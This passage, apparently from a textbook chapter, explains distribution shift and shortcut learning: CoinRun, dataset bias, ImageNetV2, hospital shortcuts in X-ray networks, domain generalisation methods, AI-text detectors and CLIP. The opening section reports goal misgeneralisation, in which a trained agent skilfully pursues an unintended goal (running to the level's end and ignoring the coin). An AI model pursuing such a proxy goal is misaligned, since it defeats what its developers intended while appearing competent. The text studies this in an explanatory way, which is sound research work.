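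In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on game levels with a coin at the end, then moved the coin to random accessible positions. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation and distinguished it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

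During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward. The agent could have learned either, much as Marcus's network could have learned to copy the last digit or always write 0. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and need not mean that the agent represents an aim internally. In practice, this differs from an ordinary error because a skilled agent can keep pursuing the wrong outcome, while an agent that has lost its skills usually just fails.

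Counting collected coins can overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since an agent that runs through a level will often touch the coin by accident. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding lava and monsters. In the same study, another agent continued learning on levels with a moved coin, without any information about rewards. That agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard one stayed stuck.

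The number of training levels mattered less than whether the coin's position varied. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed at random in the rightmost 20% of each training level. This was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels, including the other 80%, where no coin had appeared in training. Running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward, so the agent had to learn to respond to the coin itself. The developers could arrange this because they already knew which two goals the original levels did not distinguish.

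## ImageNet classifiers on newly collected photographs

Photograph collections can differ in distribution even when their makers all intend to sample the same visual world. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, showed this with a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. The classifier was correct on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

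Some of the differences reflected the collections' purposes, since some collections contained mainly street scenes and others single objects. But when Torralba and Efros cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier still correctly identified which of five collections an image came from 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

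Researchers call such differences dataset bias. Torralba and Efros measured its effect by training classifiers to find images containing a car, each on one of six collections. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high if it ranks images with cars above images without. The average score was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection, and 27.5% when they came from different ones. For locating cars within images, the score fell from 72.4% to 44.8%. These systems used hand-designed image features instead of neural networks, so the problem is not limited to networks.

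Torralba and Efros suggested several causes. Keyword searches return particular kinds of images, and photographers tend to frame objects in similar ways. For example, almost all the mugs on Google's image search had their handle on the right. Annotators may also disagree about whether something is "grass" or a "lawn", which is concept shift. A less obvious cause is the choice of images without the object. If every boat in the training data is on water and few other images show water, a classifier can use the water as a shortcut. Torralba and Efros also found that it took about four car images from the LabelMe collection to improve a car detector's score on PASCAL, another collection, as much as one PASCAL image did. They judged existing datasets "better than nothing, but not by much" for real-world use.

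### The same game with web-scale collections

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger collections: YFCC (100 million images from Flickr), CC (12 million from across the web) and DataComp (a billion from a general web crawl). A neural network trained on a million images from each correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a check, Liu and He drew three random sets from YFCC alone, and a network trained to tell them apart did no better than guessing on new images.

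They also pretrained a separate network on each of six collections. On every collection, the network pretrained on that collection had the lowest loss, but a network pretrained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss.

Two follow-up papers reached different conclusions about what the source classifier had learned. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) replaced the images with different kinds of partial information about them and trained a new classifier on each kind.

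| What the classifier received | Images with the correct source named |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| Map of object categories | 69.8% |
| Long written caption | 66.1% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |

A caption contains no pixels, so the collections must differ somewhat in subject matter. YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has more digital graphics.

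Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attributed most of the accuracy to image size. The collections have different typical resolutions, and resizing an image to fit the network leaves faint traces. When they gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When they grouped real images into three clusters by content, without using the source labels, the clusters matched the sources only 47% of the time.

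The clustering result probably understates the difference. Two collections will not form separate clusters if they contain the same kinds of images in different proportions. For example, if 90% of one camera's images and 50% of another's come from daytime, a classifier that uses only the time of day can identify the source of 70% of them. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a linear classifier on the same content features, it reached 66.9% accuracy, though those features may still carry traces of resolution. High accuracy at identifying the source does not show that an object classifier would fail on a new collection.

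### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing and tuning models on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

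For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for images from a similar period to the originals. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker received the definition of a category and a grid of 48 images, and selected the images that belonged to the category. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the proportion of these workers who selected it.

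Recht and colleagues had mixed some original test images into the grids, so they could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each original category. They drew ten new images per category to match that distribution, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers labelled the images themselves. The new CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals.

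Every model did worse on the new images.

| Test | Model | Original images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

On ImageNet, the drop in accuracy was equal to about five years of progress. It was too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point.

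### Why the ranking speaks against overfitting

Overfitting to the old test set was an obvious possible explanation. If researchers keep the models that score best on a particular set of images, some of the improvement may apply only to those images. If this had happened, the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy on new images.

They generally lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell to third place, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line described the results well:

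new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

On this line, a model with 70% accuracy on the original images gets 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the old test set therefore corresponded to an 11.1-point gain on the new one. The slope was steeper on CIFAR-10, at 1.69. If overfitting had increased with accuracy on the old test set, the slope would have been below 1. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount.

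They also gave a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If σ is 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, a classifier with 76% accuracy on the old images will get about 64% on the new ones, and a classifier with 88% will get about 79%. The ranking cannot change, because the more skilled classifier has a better chance on every image. In this example, the more skilled classifier also loses less accuracy. Recht and colleagues offered this model only as an illustration, but it shows that one would expect the ranking to stay the same if the new images were simply harder.

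### How the labelling made the new images harder

To see how much the selection of images mattered, Recht and colleagues built two other test sets from the same Flickr images. They checked that the images in all three sets were correctly labeled.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 |
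| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| Highest selection frequency | 93% | +2.1 |

ImageNetV2 appeared to be the fairest comparison, because the original images had an average selection frequency of 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. The measured frequencies were noisy because only about ten workers judged each image. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check, while the Flickr candidates included many unclear ones. If a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both had a measured frequency of 80%, the Flickr image was more likely to have reached it by chance. Matching the measured frequencies therefore produced a test set with lower true frequencies than the original.

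Engstrom and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which the new test set is a mixture of two distributions, that of the original test set and that of the unfiltered Flickr images. For one choice of the model's parameters, the original distribution makes up n/(n + 4) of the mixture, where n is the number of workers per image. The Flickr distribution would then make up 29% of the new test set with ten workers per image and 9% with 40.

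They then had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the noise, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The correction does not change the models' accuracy on ImageNetV2, but it suggests that most of the drop came from images whose category was less obvious to the workers. Recht and colleagues had suspected small differences in annotation. Their attempt still shows how easily distribution shift can arise, since a careful team with the original instructions did not notice that its images were harder.

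It is less clear whether the new images were also harder for people. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found no significant difference in people's accuracy between the original images and the new ones that were hardest for models. For ImageNet, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2020 experiment by Vaishaal Shankar and others in which people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set. This seems to conflict with the lower selection frequencies, but the tasks were different. A worker picking images from a grid may pass over one that a careful person would classify correctly.

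### Sketches, simulated snow and unusual scenes

ImageNetV2 was an attempt to match ImageNet's distribution. Other researchers built test sets that deliberately changed the distribution while keeping some or all of ImageNet's categories.

| Test set | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Original test images with added noise, blur, simulated weather or compression |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified web images that a standard network, ResNet-50, had misclassified |
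| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in a variety of scenes |

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and many artificial changes like those in ImageNet-C. On the natural shifts other than ImageNet-A, a model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set was generally a good predictor of its accuracy on the shifted images, and for ImageNetV2 it was an almost perfect one.

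### Effective robustness

This relation makes it misleading to compare models only by their accuracy on shifted images, because a model may do better there simply by being better overall. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f)).

Here β is the predicted accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted it to standard models after converting each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

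Their most accurate model, EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, got 88.3% on ImageNet. The fitted line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so the model's effective robustness was 1.1 points. Recht and colleagues' line predicts an accuracy of 1.11 × 88.3 − 20.2 = 77.8%, which gives an effective robustness of 3.0 points. Both predictions are extrapolations, because none of the models used to fit either line was as accurate as this one. Small values of effective robustness for the most accurate models therefore depend on the choice of line.

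Newer architectures mostly improved accuracy on the new photographs only by as much as their gains on the original test set predicted. The same was true of most methods designed to resist distribution shift. Robustness to artificial changes was also a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, with a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

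The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent had used an additional 300 million images, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images scored about 1.5 points above the line on ImageNetV2, but another network trained on the same 300 million images as EfficientNet-L2 scored 0.2 points below it. The gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points. CLIP, a 2021 model trained on captioned web images, later scored far above the line on several shifted test sets.

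The amount of training data alone may not explain these gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to 1/32, smaller fractions gave lower accuracy but the same effective robustness. These fractions had the same distribution as the full dataset, whereas images from Instagram come from a different source. But the experiment used only datasets smaller than ImageNet, so it doesn't show the effect of adding images to a much larger dataset.

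High effective robustness does not by itself make a model useful. Taori and colleagues also tested models on neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to the human eye. On one set of videos, networks trained to withstand adversarial changes were an average of 6.7 points above the line. But among ResNet-50 networks, this training reduced accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points. The networks were above the line because their ordinary accuracy had fallen even further.

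### Where the line bends or reverses

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similarly strong relations for satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across different architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. This is surprising because Ben-David and colleagues' bound allows models with the same ordinary accuracy to perform very differently on shifted data. But Miller and colleagues found weaker relations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images.

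The line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-A accuracy bends sharply at ResNet-50. Less accurate models do little better than guessing on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The line bends because the dataset contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Weaker models tend to get these images wrong too, but a better model can get many of them right. Images selected because one model misclassifies them may therefore not stay difficult for later models.

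The relation can reverse, so that models that are more accurate on ordinary data do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer, can together be enough to cause this. A model can fit wrong labels by relying on nuisance features. This may do little harm on familiar data but cause many errors when those features change. Shortcuts can have a similar effect if the model learns them in place of the features that matter.

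The line for a whole test set can also rise while accuracy on part of the set falls. Suppose 90% of the boats in a shifted test set are on water and 10% are on trailers. One model recognises 80% of the boats on water and 60% of those on trailers, for an overall accuracy of 78%. A second model relies more on the water and recognises 90% of the boats on water but only 30% of those on trailers, for an overall accuracy of 84%. If the second model also has the higher ordinary accuracy, the two results fit a rising line, even though the second model misses 70% of the boats on trailers.

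## X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

An X-ray contains many traces of where it was taken, such as the make of the scanner and the style of the marker for the patient's left or right side. These traces have nothing to do with disease, but if one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, a network can use them as a shortcut, much as a boat classifier can use water.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented such a case with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Zech and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on X-rays from one or both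 of the larger systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH, and tested it on new patients.

They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
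| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai alone did worse at the other hospital. A network trained on both scored much higher when tested on X-rays from both, with an AUC of 0.931, but within either hospital it did about as well as one trained there alone. The gain came from comparisons between X-rays from different hospitals, where knowing the hospital is a great help.

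Knowing only which hospital an X-ray came from is enough to predict pneumonia with an AUC of about 0.86 in the two collections. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia X-rays, and NIH supplied 80% of the others. A rule can therefore ignore the image and give every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. Because this rule produces only two scores, its AUC is the average of the two proportions, (0.91 + 0.80)/2 = 0.855. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they tried it on their test images.

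### How the network could tell

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal left-right markers were a strong cue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

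A network trained at a single hospital could have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of X-rays, compared with 32.8%).

To test whether differences in prevalence made the shortcut more likely, Zech and colleagues selected groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied each hospital's share of the cases.

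| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on both combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflated the test score. The evidence that it made the network worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana. Some of the differences between hospitals may have been concept shift, since the labelling software at Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

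### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them had taken their positive and negative images from separate sources, so any feature that identified the source also identified the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in a single Spanish region, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

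Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. On images from the other dataset, the AUC was 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This is evidence against concept shift, which was a possible explanation because some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps no visible signs in their lungs.

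They then swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image. This raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive image fell but stayed above 98%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders towards the top corners of a negative image also raised the estimate, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

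Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. For example, if more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognises the patient's sex will do better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

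Careful data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But performance can fall even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) reported in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network's AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, whose collection ended almost a year later.

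### The story of the tank detector

Long before these studies, people often illustrated the same danger with a story about tanks. In a common version, the US Army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It worked perfectly on held-out photographs but failed in the Army's own tests, because the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without came from sunny days.

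*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back to 1992, found no original report of such an experiment. The versions contradict each other on whether the network relied on the weather, the angle of the shadows or how a laboratory had developed the film. In some, it had to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones. The essay traces the story to a question about an early network that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. According to the essay, the researchers who built that network had chosen their photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

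A similar story, about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, does have a source. But the researchers trained that classifier badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice the fault. The hospital studies are better evidence because they describe the data and measure the effect.

### Why training favours shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a simple network to distinguish images of stars from images of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have told them apart by shape, by position or, because the moons were smaller, by the number of white pixels. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it shares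 weights across positions.

A shortcut can also be the best rule for the training data. Suppose half of a set of X-rays show pneumonia, and a marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images but only 50% of the images in use. The pattern in the lungs gives the correct answer for 85% of the images in both cases, and its errors are independent of the marker's.

| Rule | Accuracy where marker agrees with diagnosis | Accuracy where it disagrees | Overall accuracy in training | Overall accuracy in use |
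|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the lungs | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Using both cues doesn't solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the marker multiplies or divides the odds of pneumonia by 0.95/0.05 = 19, while the lungs do so by only 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The marker therefore outweighs the lungs whenever the two disagree, so the most accurate classifier on the training distribution always follows the marker. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 50% in use, and more images from the same hospitals would not change this.

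If the lung pattern were correct 98% of the time, the best classifier would rely on it instead of the marker. But gradient descent might still learn the marker first, because it is much easier to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent tends to find simple functions, and that with the usual logarithmic loss, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

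In the example, the error signal this loss gives for an image is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. If the network starts out predicting 50% for every image, the size of the signal is 0.5. Once the network has learned to follow the marker with 95% confidence, the size is 0.05 for the 95% of images where the marker matches the correct answer and 0.95 for the rest. The average is then 0.095, so the network learns the lung pattern from a signal about a fifth as strong as before. Further training could still correct the rule, but developers often stop when the score on held-out data stops improving. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that theory supports strong claims about these tendencies only in simple cases.

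### Equal test scores, different behaviour

If the lung pattern were instead correct 95% of the time, a network that followed it would have the same test score as one that followed the marker, and chance might determine which one training produced. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can produce many networks that have equally good test scores but behave differently on other data. In the 85% example, by contrast, the shortcut improves the test score, so every well-trained network should have the same fault.

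D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting weights used in fine-tuning. The networks had similar AUCs on the standard test set, but their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. Only 287 photographs came from that type of camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the greater variation.

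The same thing happened with ImageNet classifiers. Across 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. Their accuracy varied by about 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. BiT's larger size and broader pretraining raised average accuracy on the altered images to 46.2%, from 9.1% for ResNet-50, but researchers still could not tell from the ordinary test score which copy would do best on them.

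### Removing traces of the domain

Many researchers have tried to prevent shortcuts by training on several domains, such as several hospitals, and looking for cues that should also work in a new one. They call this domain generalisation. In the formulas below, φ is the part of the network that turns an image into features, w is the classifier that uses those features, and R_d is the error in domain d. Ordinary training minimises the total error,

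Σ_d R_d(w, φ).

Domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, adds a second classifier that tries to identify the domain from the features. The network learns to make this as difficult as possible by minimising

Σ_d R_d(w, φ) − α D(φ),

where D(φ) is the lowest error the second classifier can achieve and α sets the strength of the penalty. For X-rays, this would mean removing every trace of the hospital.

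This can also remove useful information when disease rates differ. If the features give no information about the hospital, the network must flag the same proportion of X-rays at both. Pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH were 34.2% and 1.2%, so the network's error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33 percentage points. For a network that never flags anything, they add up to 35.4 points, only 2.4 more than that minimum. Han Zhao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2019.

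One response is to compare features across sources separately for patients with the disease and patients without it, so that differences in disease rates no longer matter. But this requires each source to contain both kinds of patient. In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so a method that removed all information about the source would also remove the diagnosis.

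### Invariant risk minimisation

In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that allow the same classifier to be the best one in every domain. It minimises Σ_d R_d(w, φ) under the condition that

R_d(w, φ) ≤ R_d(v, φ) for every domain d and every alternative classifier v.

Suppose the marker agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time at one hospital and 85% at another. The best classifier would multiply the odds by 19 at the first hospital but only by 5.7 at the second. No single classifier that relies on the marker is best at both, so the method favours discarding it. If the marker agrees 95% of the time at both hospitals, the condition does not rule it out.

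Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that, even in a simple linear setting, the method may need more training domains than there are misleading features. This is a serious limitation for X-rays, because they can contain many traces of the hospital and a study may include only two or three hospitals.

### Worst-group optimisation

Worst-group optimisation, or group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of the group with the highest error instead of the average:

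minimise max_g R_g(w, φ),

where g is a group of examples. In the worked example, the groups could be the images where the marker agrees with the diagnosis and those where it disagrees. Following the marker gives a worst-group error of 100%, and following the lungs gives 15%, so the method prefers the lungs. It resembles importance weighting, except that the weights depend on the current error of each group.

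The method requires developers to know the groups, and it gives no guarantee for a hospital outside them. A large network can also memorise the training examples, which brings every group's training error close to zero. When Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied the method to neural networks in 2019, they therefore stressed regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

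### DomainBed and WILDS

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. Its test suite, DomainBed, includes photographs, sketches and cartoons of the same kinds of objects, and wildlife pictures from different locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, each on all but one domain of a dataset, and tested each network on the remaining domain.

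Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz paid particular attention to how developers choose settings such as the learning rate. In practice, developers have no labelled data from the new domain, so they must choose by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The researchers also tried choosing by accuracy in the test domain itself. This is not a fair test, but it shows what better choices might achieve.

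| Method | Average accuracy, settings chosen on training domains | Average accuracy, settings chosen on test domain | Coloured digits, settings chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 68.2% | 58.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| Worst-group optimisation | 65.5% | 68.4% | 61.2% |

Under each way of choosing the settings, none of the nine methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also outperformed earlier published results, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully.

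The main exception was a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. Invariant risk minimisation did much better than ordinary training on it, but only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on the test domain. When they chose them on the training domains, both methods were about 52% accurate, because models that use colour score higher on those domains. Across the other six datasets, invariant risk minimisation was about 1.8 points behind ordinary training, even with settings chosen on the test domain.

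WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, tested networks on shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue images from different hospitals and photographs from different wildlife cameras. Networks trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted data, and existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap.

The methods might still work in some cases despite these results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed out that each method assumes something stays the same across domains, which developers cannot test in advance. They also questioned whether some datasets were realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would normally collect a few labelled ones.

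### Medical foundation models

Medical foundation models, which developers pretrain on large medical datasets and then adapt to particular tasks, can still encode which hospital the data came from. Edwin de Jong and colleagues reported in 2025 that all the pathology foundation models they tested strongly encoded the medical centre that a tissue image came from. Classifiers built on these models seemed to use this information, because when they mistook one type of cancer for another, the confusion tended to involve images from the same centre.

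That evidence concerns tissue images. For chest X-rays, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. Its tools help developers check large X-ray collections for problems before training.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Programs that try to detect AI-written text have a similar problem. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on several collections of human and machine-written text. They set the detection threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. A detector trained on peer reviews of scientific papers caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews, but only 3.4% of machine-written texts in MAGE, a collection covering ten kinds of writing.

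Training on MAGE's broader data helped with some texts but not others. The detector trained on it caught 80.1% of machine-written texts in MAGE itself and 52.9% of the peer reviews, but only 3.8% in FAID, a collection of academic writing. Training on several collections together also left accuracy on a new collection far below its usual level.

Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of subject matter by training detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of writing and testing them on the tenth. The detectors classified many of the human-written texts as machine-generated with near certainty. Such errors can lead to false accusations that harm students or authors.

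A detector can have a high AUC and still make such errors. One had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of machine-written texts at the 1% threshold. If a few per cent of human texts get very high scores, the threshold must be even higher, and most machine-written texts fall below it.

Additional examples from the new domain helped much more. On one FAID test with an unfamiliar kind of writing, the detector correctly classified 72.7% of texts as human-written, machine-written or mixed. After further fine-tuning on labelled examples of that kind, it got 91.5% right. These detectors had at most 355 million weights, so the results may not apply to much larger models. The improvement also required labelled examples of the new kind of writing, which the developer of a general-purpose detector may not have.

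## CLIP and the effect of pretraining on web data

Labelled examples from a new domain helped detectors of AI-written text, but developers can collect them only if they know in advance which domain they will need. The alternative is to train once on data so varied that few domains are new. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Its results on shifted test sets were far better than those of any earlier classifier, and researchers have since argued about how to interpret them.

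### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and both lists have the same length. CLIP measures how well an image matches a text by the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

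OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, describes the training task: given an image, pick its real caption out of 32,768 randomly sampled ones. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, the model gives caption j the probability

p_ij = exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ),

where τ sets how sharply the model distinguishes between similar scores. Training lowers −ln p_ii, the loss for the real caption, and does the same in reverse for picking the right image for each caption. Nobody has to label anything, because the captions are already on the web.

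The trained model can classify images zero-shot. To tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the text that is more similar to the image. If the similarities are 0.28 and 0.23 and τ is 0.01, the scaled scores differ by 5, which gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. For ImageNet, the user supplies a text for each of the 1,000 categories.

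### CLIP on the shifted test sets

OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The two had the same accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test images, so that accuracy cannot explain why their results differed on the other test sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
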